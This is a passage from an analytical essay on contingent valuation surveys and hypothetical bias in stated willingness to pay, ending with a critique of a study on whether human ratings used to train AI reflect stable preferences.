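where A is the feeling that all the measures share, S is the part specific to the kind of question, and e is error. They illustrate S with an experiment on punitive damages, the sums that juries add to punish a defendant. Mock jurors awarded more against large firms than against small ones, although they were no more outraged by what the large firms had done. A sum that hurts a small firm may mean little to a large one, so the question about dollars brought in a consideration that the question about outrage did not. But A accounted for much more of the variation between cases than S did.

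High correlations are compatible with the purchase model, since someone who would pay more for rain forests than for moss would probably also call the forests more important. Answers that break the rules of preference are better evidence against the model. Visitors offered an average of $4.97 for a program to help sea turtles on the Mexican coast, but $3.48 when the headline said "reptiles", a group that includes turtles. A defender of the model could reply that the headline mentioned "several species of reptiles" and that readers may have assumed turtles were not among them. Kahneman and Ritov explain the lower offers by suggesting that "reptiles" brings a less appealing animal to mind.

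This explanation is an instance of *judgment by prototype*, in which people judge a whole category by a typical member. Someone who reads about birds dying in oil ponds may picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and her feeling about that bird determines how much she offers to pay. The picture is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000, so people should offer about the same amount in either case, as they did in the mall survey. Kahneman and colleagues found the same neglect in people looking back on a painful medical procedure, who judge it by a typical moment and largely ignore how long it lasted.

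Under this account, people do consider quantity when they see several amounts or when a number is plainly high or low, but they add it to their feeling as one more consideration. In one study, respondents read about animal species whose numbers had fallen by different amounts, and said for each how much of a $40 gift to a general environmental fund they would redirect to restoring that species. A steeper fall raised contributions by about the same sum for popular species as for unpopular ones. If respondents had been paying for the animals' survival, a steeper fall should have raised contributions more for the species they cared about more.

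Kahneman and Ritov acknowledged that a museum visitor reading headlines is in a very different position from a respondent in a long interview. They argued only that their headline results raised doubts which defenders of the full surveys should have to answer. Payne and colleagues later gave 190 citizens five surveys of realistic length, on subjects such as wolves, salmon and air quality in the Grand Canyon. The rank correlations between payments and ratings were similar to those in the headline study, so the headlines' brevity does not explain the correlations.

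The attitude account also explains why dollar answers are so noisy. People have no shared idea of how many dollars a strong feeling is worth, so two people who care equally may name very different sums. Differences between the 37 problems explained only 4 percent of the variation in payments, but 8 to 16 percent of the variation in ratings. With answers capped at $100, average offers ranged only from about $2 for Spanish moss to $24 for the burning rain forest, which implausibly suggests that the forest is worth only about ten times as much as the moss.

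### Paying to feel good

Kahneman and Knetsch had earlier proposed, more specifically, that people who offer money for a public good are buying moral satisfaction. If the satisfaction comes from supporting a good cause, a small cause may provide nearly as much as a large one. In their follow-up study, the causes people expected to find most satisfying to support also drew the largest offers.

Nickerson (1995) objected in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?* that this result is about group averages, while the hypothesis is about individuals. Suppose half the public would pay more for rivers than for parks but expects equal satisfaction from both, while the other half expects more satisfaction from rivers but would pay the same for each. Rivers would lead on both measures on average, even though expected satisfaction doesn't explain what any individual would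 pay.

Kahneman and Ritov replied that contingent valuation deals in averages. This is a fair defense of the correlations, but not of the claim about motives. Payne's study did look at individuals, and the typical correlation between a person's payments and ratings was 0.51. But those respondents rated importance, seriousness and the value of the good, not their own satisfaction, so the result supports the attitude account more than the idea that people are paying for a good feeling.

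Kahneman and Knetsch borrowed the term *warm glow* from the economist James Andreoni, who used it for the benefit that donors get from the act of giving itself. Andreoni wanted to explain why people keep donating to causes that the government already funds. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, gives a precise definition, which can be simplified as follows. Let V(Y, G, g) be a woman's well-being when her income is Y, total donations to grizzly bear protection are G, and her own donation is g. Her warm glow is worth W if

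V(Y − W, G, g) = V(Y, G, 0)

Total donations are the same on both sides, as they would be if another donor cut their gift by exactly the amount she gave. The bears are no better off, so if W is above zero, she values being a donor for its own sake.

Bishop argues that warm glow in this sense is a real benefit that people pay for, and that economists should count it. He thinks many critics instead mean that respondents get good feelings without ever having to pay. That would be a reason to distrust the answers, but Bishop finds little evidence that it causes embedding, which also occurs with private goods that offer no moral satisfaction.

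Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, criticizes the surveys but reports a result that is hard to attribute to warm glow, the feeling of virtue that comes from giving. He and Kahneman asked separate groups whether they would pay $50 for coupons for a linen shop, for a weekend in Montreal, or for both. The shares who said yes were 24, 61 and 55 percent, respectively. Adding the coupons to the weekend did not make people more willing to pay, although neither is a purchase people would be likely to feel virtuous about. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments on such effects and also found the results generally inconsistent with warm glow.

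How people are asked to pay may determine how much their answers reflect moral motives. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994) tested a psychological model of altruism and found that it explained stated payments for environmental quality, except when the survey described the payments as taxes. Kahneman and Ritov had asked for voluntary contributions, while Arrow and Solow's panel recommended asking for a vote. Evidence of charitable motives in answers about contributions may therefore be of little use in interpreting votes.

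### Preferences made on the spot

The attitude account assumes that people have at least a feeling about the good before the interview. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then form one, called a *constructed preference*, from whatever considerations they have in mind at that moment. If he is right, changing those considerations should change the answer, even when the good stays the same.

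Kahneman and colleagues tested this with two different kinds of problem: damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing in Asia, and a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, among the elderly. Each respondent judged one problem on its own, then judged the other with both in mind. Half saw the reefs first, and half saw the cancer first. The first study used 100 museum visitors. In the second, 130 residents of Austin, Texas, rated the satisfaction they expected from contributing on a scale from 0 to 6, and 261 others said how much they would pay.

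| Average answer | Reefs, seen first | Cancer, seen second | Cancer, seen first | Reefs, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, first study | 3.54 | 4.18 | 2.84 | 3.24 |
| Importance, first study | 3.78 | 4.26 | 3.24 | 3.62 |
| Satisfaction, second study | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.98 | 3.05 |
| Willingness to pay, second study | $45 | $109 | $69 | $59 |

Whether people saw the reefs or the cancer first, they rated the second problem higher on all three ratings. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people compare a problem seen alone with others of its own kind. Damage to reefs is a serious ecological problem, while a rise in one cancer among the old seems a fairly minor health problem. People consider that human health might matter more than reefs only when they see the two problems together.

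The second problem got the higher rating in both orders. Some respondents may have given higher ratings as they went along, but that can't fully explain the result, because the reefs got lower ratings when they came second than when they came first. However, respondents offered more money for the cancer in both orders, by $64 when the reefs came first and by only $10 when the cancer came first.

Dollar amounts did reverse in a study of punitive damages. Mock jurors judged a case in which a child was badly hurt because of a faulty safety cap, a case of business fraud, or both cases. Jurors who judged only one case gave median awards of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. When jurors judged both, the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud, because the fraud seemed less outrageous next to the child's injury.

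Carson and Hanemann reply that economic value always depends on context. As in the earlier example of the river and the lake, an improvement is worth less to people once they have paid for another like it. They point out that, under the standard assumptions of economics, a public good cannot have one value that holds in every context.

This reply works well for a sequence of purchases, but not for the reef and cancer problems. Substitution and shrinking income should make people offer less for whatever comes second, but people offered more for each of these problems when it came second. The researchers had also told respondents to treat the second problem as the only cause they would be asked to support.

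The economist Charles Plott offered another defense, the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, real consequences and feedback to find out what they are. Their early answers may therefore look erratic. The hypothesis is plausible for groceries, which people buy every week and can regret buying. It is a weaker defense of answers about a coast that respondents will never see, because nobody can buy it repeatedly and learn from the result.

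Carson and Hanemann also note that people violate the rules of consistent choice in real markets. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects surveys and trusts every purchase, but it does not show that survey answers are consistent. Kahneman and colleagues would agree that market choices can be inconsistent, since they suspect that feelings drive many economic decisions as well as survey answers.

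### Consumers and citizens

A person may have a firm view that is not a preference about her own life. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff described asking his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many more of them would have visited the resort than the wilderness, yet nearly all thought the plan was wrong. Sagoff argued that a price can measure their desire as consumers to ski, but not their judgment as citizens that the valley should stay as it was, which others can dispute with reasons.

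If respondents answer as citizens, it should matter to them who caused the harm. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues, 1993) found that people offered more to deal with damage caused by humans than by nature, though the effect was not large. In the later headline study, visitors offered $18.85 to save Mediterranean dolphins from pollution and $6.35 to save them from a virus. The cause made little difference for the other two problems in that comparison. The purchase model does not easily explain the dolphin result, since the dolphins are the same in both cases, but either outrage or a judgment about responsibility could explain it.

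A *protest answer* is a refusal or a zero from someone who objects to the question or the plan but may still value the good. Toxic spills ranked first of the 37 problems in importance, but only 30th in the share of visitors who would contribute anything. Those who contributed gave generously by their own standards. Kahneman and Ritov suspected that many of those who would not contribute thought cleaning up was not their responsibility, but they had not asked for reasons.

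Researchers used to drop protest answers from the data. Carson and Hanemann favor treating them as votes against the program, because the people who give them would not vote for it. Many object to some part of the plan, such as a tax on one group, and Carson and Hanemann say that no value exists apart from a plan. This approach is sensible for predicting a referendum, but it can have a perverse result when assessing damages. A respondent who votes no because they think the oil company should pay lowers the estimate of what the company owes.

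### Why do people ask for more than they would pay?

The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is a useful test because each account explains it differently. Knetsch cites a 1974 survey in which duck hunters would pay $247 on average to save a marsh but wanted $1,044 to accept its loss.

Economists long expected the sum people would pay for a good to be close to the sum they would accept to give it up. In 1991, Hanemann showed that this holds for small price changes but not when someone else decides how much of the good people get. A hunter's income limits what he can pay to keep a marsh, but not what he can ask for to give it up. If nothing he could buy would replace the marsh, even a very large sum may not make up for losing it. The two sums can therefore be far apart even when his preferences are stable.

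This explanation does not work for coffee mugs. Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. Most people in both groups kept what they had. Mugs are easy to replace, so Knetsch concludes that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. He adds that in experiments with real goods and money, the gap persisted when people valued the same thing repeatedly, which counts against Plott's hypothesis.

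Plott and Kathryn Zeiler answered in 2005 with an experiment designed so that participants would understand the procedure and have no reason to misstate their values. The gap for mugs was no longer statistically significant. Later experiments found that this result does not extend to all goods and participants, so confusion explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

Biel, Johansson-Stenman and Nilsson (2011), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap revisited*, proposed that the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up would persist for goods with a moral character, even under careful procedures. A hunter who pays to save a marsh is supporting a good cause, while one who accepts money for its destruction may feel that he has taken a bribe. On this view, asking people what they would pay differs morally as well as financially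 from asking what they would accept.

The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept should be large for wetlands, since they have few substitutes and people may feel a duty to protect them. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020) asked about protecting large areas of wetland in northern Quebec. Each respondent cast one yes-or-no vote, with separate groups for paying and for accepting. Among those who thought the survey had at least a moderate chance of influencing the government, willingness to accept was only 1.0 to 1.2 times willingness to pay. When the analysis ignored these beliefs, the ratio was implausibly large and imprecise.

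This is the best evidence that poor questions produced much of the gap in earlier surveys. Of the 45 earlier studies that Vossler and colleagues reviewed, 91 percent had relied entirely on other formats, most of which give people reasons to overstate or understate their values. But the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so people who expect the government to listen may also differ in other ways, such as how willing they are to accept compensation for a lost wetland.

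### Repeating, rewording and pairing a question

The accounts also differ in what they imply when a researcher repeats a question, changes its wording or sets it beside another.

| If answers express | Repeating | Rewording | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Answers stay the same, or settle with practice | No change unless the program, its cost or the way of paying changes | The good with the higher price also wins a direct choice |
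| Attitudes | Problems keep their order, but dollar amounts remain erratic | Answers change with the picture that the words bring to mind | The order can reverse if the problems are of different kinds |
| Moral satisfaction | Each new good cause gets a similar sum | Answers change when a gift becomes a tax | Two causes together get little more than one |
| Constructed preferences | Answers stay the same only if the same considerations come to mind | Any new consideration can change the answer | Comparison can reverse the order |
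| Citizens' judgments | Objections persist | Answers change with who is to blame and who pays | People choose what they think the public should put first |

The evidence on repetition is the least decisive. Kahneman and Ritov's visitors priced about ten problems in a row, and their offers did not fall as they went on. This is consistent with the moral satisfaction explanation, but also with people following the instructions to consider each problem separately.

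The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In one study, researchers asked people whether they would pay a certain sum to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills, then asked for the most they would pay. The average was $20.30 when the first question mentioned $5 and $143.12 when it mentioned $400. The same people's estimates of the height of the tallest redwood in California rose from 282 to 844 feet when the researchers first mentioned 1,200 feet instead of 180. Respondents could reasonably have taken the dollar figure as a hint about the seabird program's cost, but that wouldn't explain the redwood estimates. People who are unsure of a number seem to be drawn toward any number they have just considered, whether or not it concerns what they value.

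Comparing responses to pairs of problems is the best way to tell the accounts apart. Kahneman and Ritov paired seven environmental problems with seven problems of health or safety. Among visitors who offered different sums for the two problems in a pair, only 41 percent on average offered more for health or safety. When other visitors had to choose which of the two programs to keep, 66 percent chose health or safety. In five pairs of similar problems, the sums offered and the choices agreed. If respondents were inventing their answers, as Hausman supposed, the similar pairs should have been inconsistent too. The attitude account predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a single stable order of preferences.

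Kahneman and colleagues thought the choices were the better guide, because comparison makes people consider more of what matters to them. But whoever picks the alternatives can influence the result, so Kahneman and colleagues wanted a broad and impartial set. They proposed that experts and officials agree on dollar values for a few imaginary cases of environmental damage, and that the public then say where a real case falls among them. Surveys would supply the ranking, which people give fairly consistently within one kind of problem, and someone else would have to defend the dollar amounts.

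## Do people do what their hypothetical answers say?

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they actually pay or do when the choice is real. To measure it, researchers ask what people would pay for a good and also offer the same good for real money, using either the same people or two similar groups. They then divide the average stated payment by the average real payment. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice as much as they paid.

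Hypothetical answers are easiest to check against behavior when the researcher can sell the good in question. In 1987 the economists Dickie, Fisher and Gerking compared survey answers about strawberries with real purchases and found that the two agreed. Diamond, Hausman and two colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that respondents had overstated how much they would buy, by as much as 50 percent in some cases. Arrow and colleagues noted that the survey was fairly casual, and thought that even answers this far off contained some information about demand.

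Nobody can sell an unspoiled coast, so researchers studying passive-use values have to create an artificial opportunity to pay. In the early tests, they usually asked for a donation or a membership fee.

### Membership fees and trout streams

Seip and Strand (1992), in *Willingness to pay for environmental goods in Norway*, asked a random sample of Norwegians for the most they would pay to belong to the country's largest environmental association. Sixty-four people named a sum at or above the membership fee. Six of them paid the fee when the researchers then asked them to.

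Interviews with people who had not paid suggested that overstatement explained a substantial part of the gap, but that other reasons also mattered. One may be that people found it awkward to name a low sum to the original interviewers, who were members of the association. Membership is also an odd measure of how much someone values the environment, since a person can care about forests without wanting to join an association.

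In *Field Testing Existence Values*, Duffield and Patterson (1991) studied a good that few people would use directly, added water in two small Montana streams. Swamp Creek and Big Creek were potential spawning grounds for Arctic grayling and Yellowstone cutthroat trout, but had lost much of their water to other users. A new state law allowed the wildlife department to lease water and return it to the streams. The researchers helped set up a real trust fund for the leases and wrote to people with Montana fishing licenses.

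About 5,300 people received a letter from the Montana Nature Conservancy asking for cash. Another 2,400 received nearly the same letter and brochure but were asked only what they would give. A further 1,200 received a more typical academic survey from the University of Montana. The two Conservancy mailings give the cleanest comparison, and the result depends on which people are counted.

| Average taken over | Hypothetical gift as a multiple of the cash gift |
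|---|---|
| People who gave, or said they would | About 1 |
| Everyone who replied | 1.4 for nonresidents, 2.1 for residents |
| Every letter delivered | 3 to 4 |

People who said they would give named about the same sums as people who gave, but the two groups differed in size. Someone who did not want to donate had little reason to answer the cash letter but might still fill in a questionnaire, so an average over replies leaves out many people who refused by not replying. An average over all letters counts everyone who did not reply as giving nothing, including those who never opened the envelope. The cash appeal raised 20 cents per letter delivered to Montana residents, less than the postage.

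Duffield, Neher and colleagues (2007), in *Field testing existence values for riparian ecosystems*, repeated the experiment and contacted people up to five times to get more replies. Hypothetical gifts averaged about double the cash gifts for both residents and nonresidents. That gap is much smaller than the Norwegian one but still a large error for a court or regulator.

### The typical study and the average study

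In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet reviewed 29 studies that compared stated values with real ones. They found that stated values were about three times as large, according to *An addendum to: a meta-analysis of hypothetical bias* (Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi, 2014). This fits a widespread belief that people overstate by a factor of two or three.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) used stricter inclusion criteria in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They kept only willingness-to-pay studies that used the same method to obtain stated and real values, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of stated to real value was 2.60, but the median was 1.35.

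The mean and median ratios are both correct. The ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few very high ones pull the mean far above the typical result. Dividing the Alaska team's $3 billion by the mean would give about $1.2 billion, while the median would give $2.2 billion.

The median describes the typical experiment, and defenders can fairly cite it against the claim that people routinely triple their values. But someone with a new survey needs to know whether that survey is typical, and Murphy and colleagues could find no pattern in the studies with very large ratios. Until someone finds one, a new survey could be as far off as the studies that raise the mean, and no one might notice. A standard correction, such as halving every estimate, would cut the typical result too much and the worst ones far too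 little.

Their clearest finding was that overstatement grew with the amount stated. In their simplest model, the ratio of stated to actual value is about 1 for a stated value of $10, 1.5 for $21.50 and 2 for $32.50. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because a survey that happens to produce inflated answers will have both a high stated value and a high ratio. The pattern is still a concern for surveys of oil spills, where average values can exceed $100.

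Later reviews have more data but show a similar pattern. In *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies and separated those in which researchers had used some remedy for the bias.

| Review | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
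| No remedy used | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| Some remedy used | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

The lowest estimate, an average overstatement of 21 percent, comes from marketing. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) combined 115 comparisons in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. They averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of very large ones, and dropped two extreme cases with ratios of about eight and nine.

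The 21 percent figure may also be too low because of an error with logarithms. Schmidt and Bijmolt define their measure as a natural logarithm, but the values they give for the two dropped cases, 0.9079 and 0.9582, are logarithms to base 10. If the other 115 values are also to base 10, their average of 0.1889 corresponds to a ratio of 10^0.1889, or 1.54. The overstatement would then be 54 percent, which is closer to what the other reviews found.

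Hypothetical answers also tend to vary more than real payments, which the averages don't show. Stefani and colleagues went back to the studies in the 2005 review and found that the standard deviation of real payments was typically about 0.6 to 0.7 times that of stated payments. Dividing everyone's answer by the same number can correct the average, but it doesn't identify which respondents exaggerated.

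### When does it pay to answer truthfully?

All these reviews treat "hypothetical" as a single condition. In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (2007), Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that what matters is *consequentiality*, respondents' belief that their answers may affect what happens and what they will have to pay.

Suppose a woman values a program to prevent oil spills at v, meaning that v is the most she would pay for it. If the program goes ahead, everyone will pay a tax of t. Let p be the amount by which her yes vote, compared with a no, raises the chance that the program goes ahead. What she can expect to gain by voting yes is

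p × (v − t)

If v is $50 and t is $30, a yes is worth $20 times p to her. If t is $80, a yes costs her $30 times p. As long as p is above zero, however small, she does best to vote yes when v exceeds t and no when t exceeds v. If p is zero, she gains or loses nothing by her vote, so she may say yes to please the interviewer or no to end the conversation. Economic theory then makes no prediction about her answer, and the same would be true of someone who thinks no developer will read a survey about AI.

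An open-ended question, which asks for the most she would pay, does not have this property. Suppose she thinks officials will add up the answers to decide whether the program goes ahead, and will then charge everyone about $30. She values the program at $50, so she wants it to go ahead, and naming $500 helps more than naming $50. If she expects a charge of $80, she should name zero. If she thinks officials will charge each person the amount they name, she has a reason to name a small sum and hope that others name large ones. Her best answer depends on how she thinks officials will use it, and it will be $50 only by luck.

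The yes-or-no vote loses the property too if payment is voluntary. Suppose 1,000 anglers each value a restored stream at $20, and restoring it costs $5,000. Together they value it at four times its cost. But each angler can see that her $20 will hardly affect whether the fund reaches its target, and that if the stream is restored, she will benefit whether or not she gave, so she may well keep her money. Because of this *free riding*, people can donate far less than they would pay if everyone had to, or nothing at all.

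A hypothetical request for a donation has the opposite fault, because saying yes may encourage the organizers to launch the appeal but commits the respondent to nothing. So the Norwegian and Montana experiments compared an answer people had reason to inflate with a payment they had reason to withhold. The anglers' true values probably lay between the two, and a ratio of 2 can't show how much of the gap came from the survey. Duffield and Patterson recognized that free riding might matter but could not measure it. Murphy and colleagues assumed, as most researchers do, that real payments are unbiased.

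Free riding cannot be the whole explanation, however. Nobody else will pay for your strawberries, yet Atozou and colleagues found nearly the same median ratio for private goods (1.41) as for public goods (1.39). The theory can also explain this result, since a shopper who says she would buy a new product makes it more likely to reach the shops, and she can decide later whether she wants it. A simpler explanation is also plausible: people are optimistic or polite when their answers don't commit them to paying. The ratios fit both explanations.

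### Warnings and certainty questions

One remedy is to tell people about the problem. In 1999 Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced a script, called *cheap talk*, that interviewers read out before asking people how much they value something. It describes the bias, suggests why it occurs, and urges respondents to answer as if the payment were real. One recent version told people that 80 percent of respondents in an earlier study had said they would buy a product, but only 43 percent did once it was on sale.

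Another remedy is to ask people who said yes how certain they are that they would really pay, and to count the unsure answers as no. A third is to correct the figures with results from a laboratory experiment.

Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that reported results both with and without some correction. The average ratio was lower with the correction in all nine. Across the studies, the median ratio fell from 2.66 to 1.18, and the mean from 5.42 to 1.59. This is better evidence than the gap between corrected and uncorrected surveys in the 2020 review, because the comparison is within each study. But the starting ratios were unusually high, so these studies had a lot of bias to remove.

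Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, had 131 studies, enough to examine the remedies separately. Warnings, certainty questions and consequentiality each reduced the bias significantly. So did choice experiments, in which people choose among options that differ in several features as well as price. Auctions did not do much better than a simple referendum question, although many economists had favored them because bidders have a reason to bid what a thing is worth to them.

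The evidence on warnings is less encouraging when examined closely. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) examined 172 articles that used cheap talk and printed the script. Only about a tenth of the scripts contained all three parts of the original. Twelve of the articles had tested whether the warning worked. Three concluded that it did, four had mixed results, and five found no effect. The scripts in these twelve ranged from 36 to 392 words, and those that worked were not consistently longer or shorter than those that didn't.

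Even the three successes are only weak evidence that a warning makes answers more accurate. In each, the researchers compared a warned group with an unwarned group, and the warned group stated lower values for some or all of what was on offer. But telling people that others name too high a figure will push some of them to name a lower one, whether or not their own figure was too high. Neither group paid, and showing that a warning improves accuracy requires a third group that does. One of the studies that did include real purchases, of mandarin oranges in Japan, found no bias to correct.

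Certainty questions have a similar weakness. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes and rate their certainty from 1 to 10. If 45 of them choose 7 or higher and 30 choose 9 or higher, the analyst can report support of 60, 45 or 30 percent. Where real payments exist, she can pick the cutoff that matches them. For a distant coast there are no real payments to match, and a cutoff borrowed from a study of another good may not fit. The correction also turns doubtful yeses into noes but leaves doubtful noes unchanged.

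### Making the answer count

Carson and Groves's theory suggests a different remedy, giving respondents a reason to answer truthfully. Researchers tell them that officials will see the results and that everyone will have to pay if the program goes ahead. Many also ask afterwards whether respondents believed this. In 2012, Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau extended the theory to surveys in which respondents make several choices, and tested it in the field. In the later Quebec wetland survey, willingness to pay and willingness to accept nearly matched among respondents who thought the survey had at least a moderate chance of influencing the government.

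The evidence across studies supports the same conclusion but is limited. Only 17 of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected came from studies with an explicit question about consequentiality.

Real referendums are the most suitable test, because a tax that falls on everyone removes the chance to free ride. In a 2003 study, Vossler and others compared a survey about open space in Corvallis, Oregon, with a referendum there, and in 2006 Robert Johnston compared a survey with another binding public referendum. The few such tests have generally supported the surveys. They are more relevant than donation experiments to the method that Arrow and Solow's panel recommended, although towns usually vote on more local matters than an Alaskan coast.

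Consequentiality may not solve the problem, because the incentive to answer truthfully can be tiny. In theory, any chance of influence above zero is enough to make truthful answers worthwhile. But if a woman would gain $20 from the program and her answer has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the matter, answering truthfully is worth a fiftieth of a cent to her. That gives her little reason to read 39 pages about an oil spill. The Quebec result held for people who saw at least a moderate chance of influence, which suggests that the size of p matters in practice even though it cancels out of the algebra.

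Respondents also have to believe the price. If the survey states a tax of $80 but a man expects to pay $40, he will vote yes whenever the program is worth more than $40 to him, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that he values it at $80 or more. Someone who thinks the oil company will end up paying can vote yes at any price.

Researchers cannot easily settle these doubts by asking people whether they believe their answers will count, because believers and skeptics may differ in other ways too, as in Quebec. Telling a random half of respondents that their answers will count is a fairer test, but some of them will not believe it.

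The remedy also has a practical drawback. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) point out that a single yes-or-no question collects very little information from each person, so estimates of willingness to pay can be imprecise and unreliable. A yes at $45 shows only that the respondent values the program at more than $45, whether that is $46 or $4,000. An open-ended question gets a specific amount from each person, but people have less reason to state their true value.

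Diamond and Hausman make a more basic objection, which is that the theory assumes a person already knows v and only addresses whether she has a reason to report it honestly. If she had no value for the coast before the interviewer arrived, making her answer count may lead her to think harder, but her answer will still depend on what the interviewer has just told her. Voters in real referendums often face the same difficulty, and governments accept their decisions anyway, but a damage assessment has to produce a sum of money as well as a decision. If a measure passes at a tax of $40, we learn that most voters preferred it to keeping the $40, but not whether the average household would have paid $50 or $500.

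## Do the ratings used to train AI record stable preferences?

Someone with a settled preference between two options should choose the same way next week if nothing relevant has changed. Survey answers often fail this test. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people had given to political questions months or years apart, and on several issues he found very little connection between them. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People who rate AI outputs can do the same, especially when the task doesn't let them say that they don't know.

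### Four kinds of answer

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have worked hard on combining ratings without first checking whether the ratings express preferences. It sorts raters' answers into four kinds that each need different treatment.

| Kind of answer | What the rater is doing | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without a preference | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
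| Constructed preference | Judging by whatever stands out at that moment | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstanding the task, or not reading the response | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a real taste or value, even if not yet a firm one | Train on the answer |

To tell these apart, they propose checking whether a rater answers consistently when the same item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the two responses swap places, and when a related item raises the same value. A rater could pass all of these checks and still mislead the developer. For example, someone who thinks "helpful" means "comforting" could consistently rate how comforting the responses are when the developer asked how helpful they are.

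The researchers then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated requests to an AI for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a person's ratings of two similar items as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent by this rule. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, and a rater who gives different scores to different responses is not contradicting herself. In 44 of the 65, the responses also came from the same chatbot, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and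 then 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, a response that a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

These examples do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their view of which preferences are plausible. They called every inconsistent rating of a greeting a non-attitude because they could not imagine a real preference about greetings. They compared ratings that shared a prompt, response and chatbot, but apparently not the earlier conversation. One rater scored the same reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" at 100 and at 50. If the advice was better the first time, both scores could be sincere.

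PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers used it to test how wording affects ratings. One researcher judged that three pairs of requests were equivalent and that in four pairs one request was clearly worse. For the equivalent pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request for much the same help in other words. For the other four pairs, the rater scored the worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points in 8 percent of cases, though the paper acknowledges that some of these raters may simply have had unusual values.

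### Who would a filter remove?

The study's best-known result is that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests, and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. What this means depends on how the researchers defined inconsistency, and here they did not use repeated or reworded requests. They had language models sort the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

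inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

where variance measures how spread out the scores are, and each random set has as many scores as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across requests picked at random. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

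But people can have good reasons to give different scores within a theme. Suppose two people each rate five requests about privacy, and that for each person, sets of five scores picked at random from all their ratings have an average variance of 1,000. The first person gives 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, for a variance of 50 and a ratio of 0.05. The second gives 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, for a variance of 1,000 and a ratio of 1. By this measure, the second person seems to be answering at random. But PluriHarms includes a question about where a bank's chief executive went to college, which raters scored at 6 on average, and one about what personal details a school keeps on its pupils, which they scored at 51. If both questions count as privacy, a careful rater should score them very differently, and a filter based on this ratio could remove her for doing so.

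The filter would also tend to remove raters who see less harm, because the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and her average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward permissiveness. Another explanation for the correlation is that people who find nearly everything in a theme harmful give scores close to 100, which leaves little room for variation. In that case, the filter would make the AI stricter by excluding people who sincerely disagree about how strict it should be. Age, sex, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group, but it could still exclude people in any group who hold unusual views.

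Both headline numbers also need qualification. The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are of equal size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. The majority verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The researchers did not try removing a random half, which would have shown how many verdicts flip by chance. The result is good evidence that a harm label from five people depends heavily on which five they are, but weak evidence that the people removed had no real preferences.

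### Asking the same question again

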